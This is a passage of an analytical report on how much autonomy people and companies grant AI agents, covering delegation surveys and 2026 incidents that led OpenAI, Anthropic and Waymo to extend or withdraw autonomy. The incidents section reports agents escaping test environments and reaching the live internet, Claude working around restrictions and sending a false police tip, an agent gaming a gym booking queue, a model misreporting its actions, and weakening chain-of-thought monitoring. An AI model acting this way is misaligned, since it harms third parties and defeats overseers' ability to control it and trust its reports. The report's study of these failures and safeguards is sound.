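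Herdağdelen and colleagues strengthened the agents' preferences to measure the effect, and they tested a single task with one model, Claude Opus 4.8. Ordinary agents may push less hard. Both options were also reasonable, so an analyst could give way with little to lose and still be in charge of the analysis. The experiment doesn't show whether the analysts would have accepted a bad method as readily.

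The effect on the final advice was weaker. When the agent favoured extending the programme to every farm, 54% of analysts recommended this, compared with 36% when it favoured a different approach. With about 25 people in each group, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The recommendation depended more on the results of the analysis and on the cooperative's threshold for success.

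On other data, the choice of method can reverse the answer. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) reports that AI agents given opposing prior beliefs and the same data often reached opposing conclusions, partly because they preferred final analyses that agreed with those beliefs. The test covered fields from public health to political science. A person who approved each choice of method in such a project could end up approving either conclusion.

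The experiment makes Anthropic's figure of 70% harder to interpret. Claude Code most often stops to offer a choice between approaches, and the user who picks one may get the credit for a planning decision. If agents influence those choices even half as strongly as they did in the experiment, users direct less of the work than the records suggest. This influence wouldn't affect decisions users made before the agent suggested anything, such as what to build.

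It also weakens the link between keeping a person involved and keeping that person in control. If an office required an analyst to approve every method, its logs would show full human involvement, even though the agent could have settled most of the questions. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents present the case for both options and ask for the specialist's view before giving their own. Asking first may not be enough by itself, since analysts who had already stated a view gave it up in 60% of the cases where the agent disagreed.

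## Surveys of what people want to delegate

Surveys can ask people which tasks they don't delegate to agents, and why. A traveller may want to approve a hotel because the agent might book the wrong week, or because they like choosing hotels. The first reason should fade as agents make fewer mistakes, but the second should last however good agents get. If enough people have the second reason, it would be a barrier to autonomy separate from capability and reliability.

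### What workers would hand over

Shao, Zope and colleagues at Stanford University (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025. For each task from the workers' own jobs, the researchers first prompted them to think about how much they enjoyed it and whether they feared losing their job. Workers then rated how much they would want an AI system to do the task if it could do it "completely", from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely).

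The average was above 3 for 46.1% of the 844 tasks. Only 7% averaged 4 or more, and only 6% averaged 2 or less. Tax preparers most wanted to hand over scheduling appointments with clients, which scored the maximum of 5. Airline and other ticket agents gave tracing lost baggage 1.5, and editors gave writing articles 1.6, both near the bottom. When workers were at least moderately in favour of handing over a task, their most common reason was to free up time for more valuable work (69%).

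The ranking of individual tasks is unreliable. After Shao and colleagues adjusted for workers' backgrounds and attitudes, differences between tasks explained only about 5% of the remaining variation in ratings. They collected some 7,000 ratings, or about eight per task at most, so the tax preparers' perfect 5 may be the opinion of a handful of people. Given these figures, only about 30% of the variation in the tasks' average scores reflects the tasks themselves, and the rest depends on who happened to answer.

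Workers also rated how much human involvement they wanted, on a scale from H1, where the agent handles the task alone, to H5, where it can't function without continuous human input. H3, an equal partnership, was the most common answer in 47 of the 104 occupations. Shao and colleagues had 52 AI experts rate what was feasible. Workers chose more human involvement than the experts on 47.5% of tasks, the same on 26.9% and less on the rest. Where the experts chose H1, travel agents mostly chose H2 and financial examiners chose H4. Aerospace engineers chose less human involvement than the experts did.

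Shao and colleagues call the workers' answers their "desired" level, but they asked workers how much collaboration would be "needed" to complete the task effectively. A financial examiner who chose H4 may have wanted to stay in charge, or may have thought an AI working alone would get the examination wrong. The examiner might have been right about the AI, since the experts agreed only moderately with one another and had never done the job.

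The spoken interviews that opened the survey are more informative about motives. About 28% of workers expressed fears or other negative feelings about using AI in their work. Of those, 45% distrusted its accuracy or reliability, 23% feared for their jobs and 16% objected to its lack of human qualities. This last group included people who wanted to keep creative control or make their own decisions. Distrust of AI's accuracy or reliability was therefore nearly three times as common as a wish for control, even counting everyone in that group, at least among workers talking about the AI of early 2025.

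### Unreliability comes first, but not by much

Unreliability was also the most common worry in Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a study led by Saffron Huang. For one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed by Claude, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. Claude asked them whether AI could develop in ways that go against their values, then sorted the answers into categories, often placing one answer in several. Unreliability came up in 26.7% of interviews, jobs and the economy in 22.3%, and loss of human autonomy in 21.9%.

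These figures compare fear of error with the wish for control less directly than they seem to. The autonomy heading covers AI making decisions without oversight, people becoming passive, and employers or companies forcing AI on people. Someone with all three worries might still gladly let an agent book a flight. The participants were also existing users who had volunteered to talk about AI, and many of them had several worries, including unreliability.

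A separate analysis of the same interviews gives a better reason to expect the worry about errors to fade. Of the people who said unreliable answers got in the way of good decisions, 79% had experienced the problem themselves, so their worry should weaken if they run into it less often.

*Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults from February 2026, in which 51% said they never used a chatbot. Among these non-users, 60% named lack of interest as a major reason, 54% worries about their personal information and 45% distrust of the answers. Two-thirds thought they were unlikely to start within a year. More accurate models would do little to win over people who aren't interested. But the survey was about chatbots, and people who don't want to chat with an AI might still want one to do tasks for them, such as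 filing a tax return.

### Would you let an AI spend your money?

The share of people who would let AI buy things for them ranges from 9% to 69% across polls. The lowest figure comes from the consultancy Accenture, as reported by Chain Store Age, and the highest from the marketing agency Croud, as reported by ConsumerAffairs (2026). Gartner (2026), a research firm, surveyed 322 US consumers in January. YouGov asked 1,000 Americans five questions in a survey it wrote with a guest on its talk show. The card network Visa has also published a poll, which Chain Store Age covers.

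| Poll | What people would accept | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accenture | An agent that shops by itself and completes purchases | 9% |
| Gartner | AI making the purchase decision, in the most favourable product category | 11% |
| Visa | AI spending money by itself without limits | 27% |
| Visa | AI spending any amount without approval | up to 40% |
| YouGov | Very or somewhat likely to let AI make purchases for them | 42% |
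| Croud | AI buying something without approval of that transaction | 69% |

Much of the spread probably comes from the wording. A person can consistently refuse to give an agent full control of their shopping and still let it reorder washing powder. Accenture, Visa and Croud also sell services to companies interested in this market, so Gartner and YouGov are somewhat better guides, though Gartner's sample is small and YouGov didn't specify whether the buyer would approve each purchase. Among YouGov respondents who were likely to use such an agent, 53% wanted to approve purchases even below $100 and 28% wanted to approve every purchase, according to EMARKETER's *AI agents gain traction in ecommerce, driven by Gen Zers and millennials*.

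Willingness to delegate also varies with the purchase and the person, which a single percentage doesn't show. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) found that whether a shopping agent should buy without asking depends on price, urgency and whether the buyer can undo the purchase, as well as on how well the product fits. A few examples of a person's own decisions identified that person's limit on buying without asking better than any choice of model or instructions.

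Some of the conditions people set concern who pays for mistakes. In Forrester's *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents*, consumers asked for spending limits, approval, strong protection and good customer support. They weren't confident that anyone would protect them, and they expected the AI company to take responsibility for a bad purchase. If a refund guarantee would satisfy these consumers, they don't value approving each purchase for its own sake.

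### Empowered or replaced

Some people would probably mind delegating even to a perfect agent. *Consumers and Artificial Intelligence* (Puntoni, Reczek and colleagues, 2021) draws on psychology and sociology to explain why the same delegation can please one person and upset another. Delegation can empower people by freeing them for things they enjoy more or do better, but it can also make them feel replaced.

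People like to credit results to their own skill. An angler who lets AI choose the spot and the bait may catch more fish but feel they have cheated. People also lose practice at what they delegate. Puntoni and colleagues quote the journalist John Seabrook, who began to write "I am pleased" to his son, accepted Google's suggestion of "I am proud of you" instead, and then wondered how soon the machine would be thinking for him. People can also lose the sense that they can bring about what they want, as with the tourists who followed their satnav into the sea.

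Better models would make only the satnav problem less common. They could make the angler's and the writer's problems worse, because less of the result belongs to the person when the machine supplies more of the skill. But Puntoni and colleagues also found that a little control may be enough to restore people's confidence. They cite an experiment in which people became more willing to use an imperfect but superior algorithm once they could adjust its output, even slightly. A lasting wish for control might therefore lead to agents that offer a few choices and do everything else alone.

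*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 US adults with experience of AI about 45 everyday and work tasks between April and July 2026. As in the Stanford survey, respondents had to imagine that an AI could do the whole task. They wanted it to do the entire task in 15% of cases and none of it in 16%. They were most keen to delegate travel and communication, and least keen to delegate mental health and emotional support, where 32% of answers were "none".

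Each extra point of trust in the agent, on a five-point scale, was associated with 0.47 points more delegation, and each extra point of worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling was associated with 0.08 points less. The association with trust was therefore about six times as large, although people who generally like AI may give high scores to both trust and delegation. The association with worry was small, but it remained in these data after Wheeler and colleagues controlled for trust.

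The importance of trust is surprising because respondents were supposed to assume the AI could do the job. They may have doubted its motives, but worries about privacy had no separate association with delegation. More likely, they never fully accepted the assumption. If so, telling people to imagine a capable AI doesn't remove their fear of error, and that fear also influenced some of the answers in the Stanford survey.

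Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people want "bounded autonomy", with AI doing much of the work and a person keeping the final say. In 48% of their answers about how the AI should work, respondents asked it to do the task itself, but in only 9% did they explicitly keep the right to review, approve or override. Many of those who asked for help or suggestions (66%) may have assumed that they would decide.

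### An email that nobody approved

*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) comes closest to direct evidence that people want control over agents. In its experiment, 20 computer science students used OpenClaw, an open-source agent, for five tasks. In one task, the agent emailed a professor without first showing the student a draft. When students rated how much they wanted the agent to ask first, this task averaged 4.65 out of 5, compared with 2.4 to 2.85 for the others. All 20 named the missing confirmation as the riskiest part.

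Most of them thought the email was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", meaning that people regret what the agent did without permission, not the quality of its work. People did not react this way when the agent checked which assignment file to submit, even though a mistake there would have been more serious, because the student would still make the submission.

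This regret can still come from fear of error. The email had the lowest success rating of the five tasks, 3.7, while the others scored at least 4.3. One student had told the agent to send the email but still thought it should have stopped first, because they might have wanted to add or remove context the agent couldn't have known about. One good email also doesn't show that the next will be good. The study had 20 students, all from one department, so it can show that the reaction exists but not how common it is.

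*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) measured what people might give up to stay in control. In the study, 243 people played bargaining games in groups of three, with the same AI model in three roles. As an advisor it suggested offers, as a coach it commented on the player's own offers, and as a delegate it played the turn. Of the players, 44% preferred the advisor and only 19% preferred the delegate, but groups' total gains rose significantly only when they had access to the delegate. With the advisor and the coach, players often changed or ignored offers that would have left the group better off.

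The players seem to have given up gains to keep control, but they may not have known they were doing so. Some of the benefit from a delegate went to the other players, and there was only suggestive evidence that it helped the person who used it. Someone who thinks they bargain better than the AI will also prefer an advisor, because they expect the AI to make more mistakes. A clearer test would be to show players the AI's record before they choose.

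### A survey that could separate the two

A survey could vary how often the agent fails and ask what people would pay to approve its work. Suppose an agent succeeds with probability *p*, a failure costs *L* dollars and approval catches every failure. The most that somebody who weighs risks evenly should pay for an approval step is

(1 − *p*)*L* + *k*

where *k* is the value they put on deciding for themselves, minus the bother of doing so. For the $500 ticket, protection against error is worth $5 at a 1% failure rate and $20 at 4%. Somebody who would pay $8 in the first case and $23 in the second has a *k* of $3, and would still pay that much to approve the bookings of a perfect agent. For anyone who finds approval a chore, *k* is negative.

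It is hard to get people to believe the failure rate they are told. A study could let them use an agent on their own tasks for some weeks and promise a random half of them full compensation for any mistake. If that half stopped asking to approve the agent's actions, their aim was protection from mistakes. "Mistake" would have to include booking a hotel that matched the instructions but that the traveller would never have chosen. Otherwise, people who kept checking the agent's actions because it didn't know their tastes would seem to want control for its own sake.

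A survey could also ask some respondents about a human assistant with the same record as the agent. If they would let the assistant book unsupervised but not the agent, they distrust AI in particular. Other respondents could choose between approving a booking beforehand and cancelling it free of charge within a day. Those who are happy with cancellation don't mind the agent acting first. Asking people to tick their reasons from a list would be much less informative, because they can sincerely tick both fear of errors and a wish for human judgement.

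### What people say and what they do

What people say they want to delegate is a poor predictor of what they do delegate. In a poll by the logistics company Radial, reported by Chain Store Age, 58% of consumers were open to placing orders through an AI assistant, but only 6% had done it. In the Stanford data, the ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of Claude's usage around the start of 2025. Some of these people may not have had a product that did what they wanted.

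AI use can also grow while opinion of it worsens. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* compares a survey of 5,154 US adults, conducted in July 2026 and ending on 1 August, with one from late 2024. The later survey drew on volunteers from online panels, whom the researchers weighted to match the population. The share who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% to 72%, while the share who were angry about AI rose from 19% to 30%. Daily users were about as likely to be worried as everyone else (48% compared with 50%).

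Experience seems to make people more willing to delegate a particular task. Wheeler and colleagues found that people who had already used AI for a task wanted it to do more of that task, and experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions individually. But people who were keener to delegate may have started using AI earlier, which could also explain both findings. Puntoni told The Indian Express that he expects reluctance to ease as people use AI and come to trust it, but that most people will remain unwilling to hand over some decisions. He also thinks many people will never choose an agent, because companies will add agents to software those people already use.

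On balance, people's reluctance to delegate comes more from fear of errors than from a wish for control, particularly for chores such as booking and scheduling. The wish for control seems most likely to last for tasks whose value lies partly in doing them oneself, such as writing, design or comforting a friend.

### When the employer decides

Employees' wishes may not matter much at work. In the Rutgers survey, 44% of employed adults used AI for work and 31% said their job required it. If everyone who is required to use AI does so, about seven in ten of those who use it at work have to. The survey had no question about how much autonomy employers wanted the AI to have, so it doesn't show whether workers are also under pressure to stop supervising it.

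Investment doesn't follow workers' wishes closely either. Shao and colleagues matched start-ups from Y Combinator, an investor in young companies, to the tasks in their survey. Tasks that workers were reluctant to automate made up 44% of the survey and 41% of the matches, so the start-ups avoided them only slightly. A language model did the matching, and the companies may have planned to assist workers rather than replace them.

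Employers care about output and cost, so a cheap and reliable enough agent could take over a task that a worker enjoys. Employers are also liable for mistakes, which could make them more cautious than their staff. The two may agree, as they seem to at OpenAI, where staff said they would give up many colleagues before their coding agents. When they disagree, the employer usually decides which software the company uses.

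The public can still limit what employers do. Fewer than one in ten people in the Rutgers survey would let AI make the final decision on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure, and 59% wanted strict regulation of AI. Somebody else delegates these decisions, and the respondent has to live with them. A bank may be satisfied with an agent that is right more often than its loan officers, but a rejected applicant may still want a person to be responsible for the decision, and a law could require that.

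## Cases in which autonomy was extended or withdrawn

In the second half of 2026, several organisations publicly changed what their AI systems were allowed to do. They let the systems work alone on a larger scale than before or withdrew permissions they had previously given, and they usually explained why.

### Ten thousand agents and one proof

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI set a new internal model to work on the unsolved Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. One is whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down and give infinite speeds. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents working together proved that this can happen, 88 hours after the first agents started.

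The agents could run code, exchange messages within their group and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI isolated and monitored them. Within those limits, nobody directed their steps or could have done so, because they sent 2.7 million messages while solving the problem, more than eight a second. At ten seconds a message, one person would need about three and a half years of 40-hour weeks to read them all.

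People directed the project as a whole. They gave some groups versions of the question that called for a proof and others versions that called for a disproof. After nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours, OpenAI's researchers moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and gave them that solution to build on. They also switched to a further-trained version of the model partway through and used Codex to pass useful ideas between groups. According to Adevărul, Ethan Mollick considered this coordination relatively simple because the agents in each group organised themselves.

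OpenAI could let the model work unchecked because it could verify the finished proof. GPT-6 Astra, a weaker model than the one that found the proof, spent 17 hours translating it into Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step. Scientific American notes that this all but guarantees that the proof is correct. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question, but that is much less work than following the argument. Under the decision rule for unchecked work, even agents that nearly always fail can work alone on such a problem, since the checker rejects wrong proofs and a failed attempt wastes only computing time. Computing time can still be expensive. OpenAI's executives put the cost of the solution in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

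The run is strong evidence that a company will give agents great freedom on a checkable task, but it provides little evidence about other work. It is also a success among several attempts, since OpenAI tried every open Millennium problem and a few others. Less than half of the text its agents produced was about Navier–Stokes.

Lean can verify that a proof is correct, but it can't verify that 10,000 agents stayed inside their test environment while they looked for it.

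### Two pauses in three months

In July, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company halted research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that reach the internet, then reviewed each one to decide whether it could safely resume. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. On 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

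OpenAI resumed training with closer monitoring. Software now inspects what the models do in training and tests, and OpenAI aims for an alert within 30 minutes of any sign of trouble. Staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false, or they are expected to pause the run. The monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI says it will not bill customers for that computing power, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

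The new arrangements partly failed on 20 September. An agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, the same kind of access that the Navier–Stokes agents had, but it got onto the live internet and contacted a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run stopped only about two and a half hours later. OpenAI's August rules called for a response within half an hour.

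OpenAI then stopped training, evaluation and tool use for all its most capable models. It also decided not to resume training the model involved, even though the training had correctly penalised the agent's actions, as IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports. Other training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*.

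In November the company introduced Control Room, a central service that every research job must check with before its model can produce more output. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that output ends within 35 seconds of a stop order, and that the service blocks every request if it fails. This shortens only the delay after the order, because a person or a program must still decide that an alert is real. Any research job in which a model acts as an agent also needs an approved safety case, a structured argument about its risks based on evidence.

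OpenAI now expands a model's access in stages. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published by the company, says that frontier models train without live internet access and need one safety review before employees can use them for practical work and another before customers can. At the employee stage, the models can reach more of the internet, along with the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

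OpenAI mainly took away access. Its new safeguards rely on isolation and automatic monitors rather than on people approving each action, so an agent in a sealed environment can still work for days without human direction. The Navier–Stokes agents did so between the two pauses.

### A false tip to the police

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it began reviewing old transcripts and found signs that Claude models had reached the internet during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the evaluations had resumed by the end of August, along with most of the reinforcement learning the company had paused for several weeks. Some high-risk training environments were still waiting for manual review.

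In October, after a wider search turned up more cases, Anthropic reported that Claude had submitted real forms on live websites, run commands on a university's server and accessed public data that normally costs money. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic describes most of this as persistence, meaning that when a restriction kept Claude from finishing a task, it worked around the restriction instead of stopping.

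Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in or sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. In another test, Anthropic had told the same model to stop before the final submission, but it submitted several times after incorrectly predicting that another confirmation page would appear. Clearer instructions might have prevented the police tip, but not the repeated submissions.

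The tip did little harm because the police department's system marked it as spam. But the model sent it on 18 July, and Anthropic didn't discover it until 28 September, more than ten weeks later. An agent can therefore appear to have a clean record for a long time because nobody has checked what it did.

Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, where previously it had done so only for some high-risk and cybersecurity ones. The cutoff will last until the company confirms that its safeguards reliably catch such behaviour. In a test, the new safeguards blocked every reported case, but the company already knew about those cases, so the result is weak evidence of how well the safeguards would catch a new one.

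Anthropic announced no change to web access in its customer products. The same model can therefore have less access in Anthropic's own tests than on a customer's computer, so capability can't be the only reason for the limit. Evaluations do put models under unusual pressure. Many of the October cases began with unclear or impossible tasks, and Anthropic says that cybersecurity tests in particular favour persistence and run many thousands of times. But customers also ask for impossible things, and they would notice at once if Claude lost web access, which gives Anthropic a commercial reason to try other safeguards in its products first.

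### Safer than human drivers, but off the freeway

A public authority can withdraw permission for driverless taxis. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, began carrying passengers on freeways with nobody behind the wheel in November 2025. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master" (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). Collisions at freeway speeds are more severe, and roadworks and police operations can look different from those on city streets.

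On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo robotaxis drove between cones into freeway lanes closed for roadworks near San Francisco, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). Waymo suspended its freeway rides, recalled all 3,871 of its cars for a software update and began returning to freeways in July. On 5 November, three cars entered another closed construction zone. The next day, one tried to get past patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

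On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions in the construction zones, but it also suspended freeway rides in other states. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the company kept testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. Its cars were still making over half a million driverless trips a week on city streets.

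California's freeway ban is hard to reconcile with Waymo's overall safety record. According to the company's own analysis, cited in Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026), its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) analysed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling.

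But a fleet with a low average crash rate can still be dangerous in some conditions. As an invented example, suppose one mile in a thousand runs through roadworks, and the cars crash a hundred times as often as human drivers there and 82% less often everywhere else. If human drivers crash equally often on both kinds of road, the fleet would still have 72% fewer crashes than human drivers overall. The DMV could therefore accept Waymo's figures and still worry about road workers.

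Another reason for caution is that all the cars depend on the same company's software. The police can deal with a person who drives into a closed lane, but when a Waymo does it, many other Waymos may make the same mistake in the same situation, as seven did in May. It therefore makes sense to judge the fleet's repeated failures at roadworks as those of a single driver.

The ban could still do harm, because some passengers will take a freeway ride with a human driver instead. If Waymo's safety advantage extends to ordinary stretches of freeway, more of them will be injured. In that case, Kapoor and colleagues' criticism of resistance to self-driving cars would have some merit. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* notes that losing freeways could also change the length and cost of trips.

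The California DMV's order was narrow, barring Waymo's driverless cars from freeways but not from city streets. Rules the DMV adopted in April allow such partial restrictions. Waymo can return to freeways once it shows that its cars detect and respond properly to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The DMV had heard about fixes before, but the November incidents happened after Waymo had already taken corrective action.

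### A place in a gym class

An Australian man asked his personal agent, which ran on OpenClaw and used Claude, to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The Indian Express reports that the agent got around the gym's booking rules, reserved classes weeks before bookings opened and removed somebody who was ahead of him in the queue. The man had given it a goal and let it choose the method, but he hadn't authorised it to use any means necessary.

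The agent's owner had little to lose from this, because the harm fell on the gym and on the person who lost their place. If he had weighed only his own losses against the trouble of checking the agent, he could reasonably have left it alone. The Indian Express mentions no change to the agent's permissions afterwards. A user's permission is a good guide to an agent's reliability only if the user suffers from its mistakes or is accountable to the people who do.

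Users may still want limits for their own benefit. The Indian Express cites research, collected by Stefano Puntoni and Thomas McKinlay, in which people were most willing to adopt agents with moderate decision-making power. Agents with less power seemed less useful, while agents with more power reduced people's sense of freedom and control. Puntoni and McKinlay suggest that being able to pause or reverse an agent's actions can help users keep control after delegating. This ability would help the person displaced from the gym class only if the agent's owner chose to use it.

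In the same months, other consumers gave personal agents more access, while the laboratories reduced their own agents' access. Mollick described an agent that found a mistake in a letter to his local government and prepared a correction. Unlike the gym's agent, it let him review its work before anyone else was affected.

### What came back, and when

The withdrawals look temporary when one lists them with the conditions for ending them.

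| What stopped | When it came back | Condition for return |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's freeway rides (May) | From July | A software update |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for release (summer) | After two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| Anthropic's higher-risk reinforcement learning (summer) | Mostly after several weeks | Software that catches attempts to leave the test environment |
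| Training and tool use for OpenAI's most capable models (September) | Training after 11 days | No live internet access |
| Live internet in Anthropic's internal evaluations (October) | No date set | Safeguards that reliably catch unintended actions |
| Waymo's freeway rides (November) | No date set | Evidence that the cars can handle roadworks and emergency vehicles |

All the conditions concern how well the system behaves or how well its operator can contain it. Nobody permanently banned AI from freeways or the internet. No limit stayed in place after the system had met the condition, so none of these cases is evidence that permission is a separate barrier.

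The same permissions had to be withdrawn again. Waymo's cars had been back on freeways for less than four months when California barred them. OpenAI's second pause came about five weeks after it announced the safeguards that followed the first. Each operator had fixed what it thought was wrong, but the system failed again, in Waymo's case in much the same way. If this continues, some restriction may nearly always be in force, even if each one is temporary. During its first year on freeways, Waymo's service was suspended for roughly ten weeks, or about a fifth of the time.

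These cases can't show how often autonomy is extended or withdrawn, because they became public when something went wrong or a company had a result to announce. The video of the Waymo and the patrol cars drew more than 3.3 million views, but people have little reason to film cars that slow down properly. An office that lets its agent send emails without approval is also unlikely to announce it, so public cases probably overstate how often people withdraw permission compared with how often they extend it. But the false police tip went unnoticed for ten weeks, and other failures may never have been discovered.

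The laboratories also chose what to publish about their own models, and their findings often came from tests that differed from ordinary use. In Anthropic's July incidents, for example, the models ran without the safeguards that customers' versions have. As of early December, it is too soon to tell whether the most recent restrictions, such as those that began in October, are temporary or permanent.

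### Does more capability mean less permission?

People who expect AI systems to keep needing human permission can point out that a more capable agent can do more damage. Greater capability can make failures rarer but more damaging, and whether to check an agent's work depends on both. Autonomy therefore grows with capability only if the failure rate falls faster than the damage per failure rises. Suppose an older model fails on 1% of jobs at an average cost of $10,000, for an expected loss of $100 per unchecked job. A newer model fails half as often, but each failure costs three times as much, so its expected loss is $150. If checking a job costs $120, the older model should work unchecked and the newer one shouldn't.

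On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that its model Astra might have "critical" cybersecurity capability, the company's highest category of concern. From then on it required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, instead of only in training and evaluations, and it applied its strictest security to work involving the model. OpenAI said it did this because of what Astra might be able to do, and it acted without waiting for the model to fail.

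OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but decided not to after safety tests found that it sometimes carried on without asking for permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe and misreported what it had done. It had also become less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task got hard. In ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between persisting through difficulty and staying within the assigned task, both of which the company wants.

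This is the best evidence that permission can fall as capability rises, because the trait that makes an agent useful on long jobs seems close to the one that caused the problem. Soares predicted something like this when arguing that skill at long tasks comes with a drive to get past obstacles. In most of Anthropic's October cases, the model also failed to stop at an obstacle. If a developer trains a model for persistence but not for restraint, it may trust the model less even though the model can do more.

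OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated critical, but then held back GPT-6.1 because of its behaviour. If OpenAI had based its decisions only on how much damage the models could do, it would have withheld both. The UK's AI Security Institute had found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, Mint reports, though none of the attacks affected a real system. The Anthropic model that sent the false police tip was one of the company's smaller ones. Capability raised the standard that a system had to meet, but whether the system met it depended on its behaviour and safeguards.

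Past decisions to withhold models have not limited AI in general for long. ITPro reports that OpenAI held back an early GPT model in 2019 as too dangerous. Three years later, the company released ChatGPT, a far more capable system, to everyone. This precedent applies less well to models that can break into computers, because the 2019 model could only write text.

Much depends on whether safeguards improve as fast as models do, and one important safeguard is getting weaker. Developers monitor agents partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research, including some from Anthropic, which found that this reasoning does not always accurately describe the model's aims. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that the company's ability to rely on the written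 reasoning was "progressively diminishing". Newer models can manipulate it, and can finish some complex tasks without writing any.

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Pachocki expects AI progress to be increasingly limited by how far developers trust their monitoring. If so, the conditions for restoring a withdrawn permission would get harder to meet with each generation of AI systems, and the need for permission could become a lasting barrier without anyone deciding that it should.

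OpenAI, by contrast, expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, so that its defences improve as the models they contain become more capable. It already has teams of its strongest models try to escape from their own test environments. ANI's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations* reports that Anthropic thinks alignment training may not be enough by itself, and wants restricted access and constant monitoring as well. Neither company has shown that its approach will keep up with more capable models. The September failure at OpenAI happened after the company had spent weeks strengthening its defences with such tests, although the monitor caught it.

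In these cases, how much autonomy a system gets depends mostly on how reliable it is, but people demand more reliability from more capable systems. This makes autonomy harder to forecast, because a model could improve steadily and still fall further behind the standard for working alone with full access.

### Holding back the strongest models

When OpenAI announced its first pause in August, Anthropic said it did not need to do the same. By the end of the month, Anthropic was calling for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" across the industry, and some of its leaders and many of its employees had signed a letter asking for more coordination. In September, Anthropic's executives called on developers to slow down, and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*.

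Anthropic's two positions are compatible, since a company can think both that it is safe to continue alone and that everyone should slow down together. They are also relevant to Karnofsky's claim that many AI companies don't want to slow down. Statements of support are easy to make, so the pauses are stronger evidence of willingness to slow down. OpenAI wrote that securing its research had brought "great cost and delays", which it accepted without any promise that rivals would wait. Still, the September halt lasted only 11 days, which is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a competitive position.

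Pachocki went further than most executives, writing, in Kahn's account, that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, but also thought that the need for defensive systems was the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. Kahn finds this reasoning circular. It also favours giving defensive agents more autonomy, because an agent that waits for a person's approval may respond too late to an attack by other agents.

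Proposals for outside rules differ mainly in who would decide. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It admits that matching the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings unplanned behaviour. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argues that capability has outpaced several risk management practices, especially during development. The institute wants to help develop best practice that could later contribute to formal standards, but isn't trying to impose requirements itself.

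*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal from November, would have federal agencies sort models into hazard levels, each with its own mandatory safeguards. Independent examiners would work inside the companies. The law would require stronger protection for more dangerous models.

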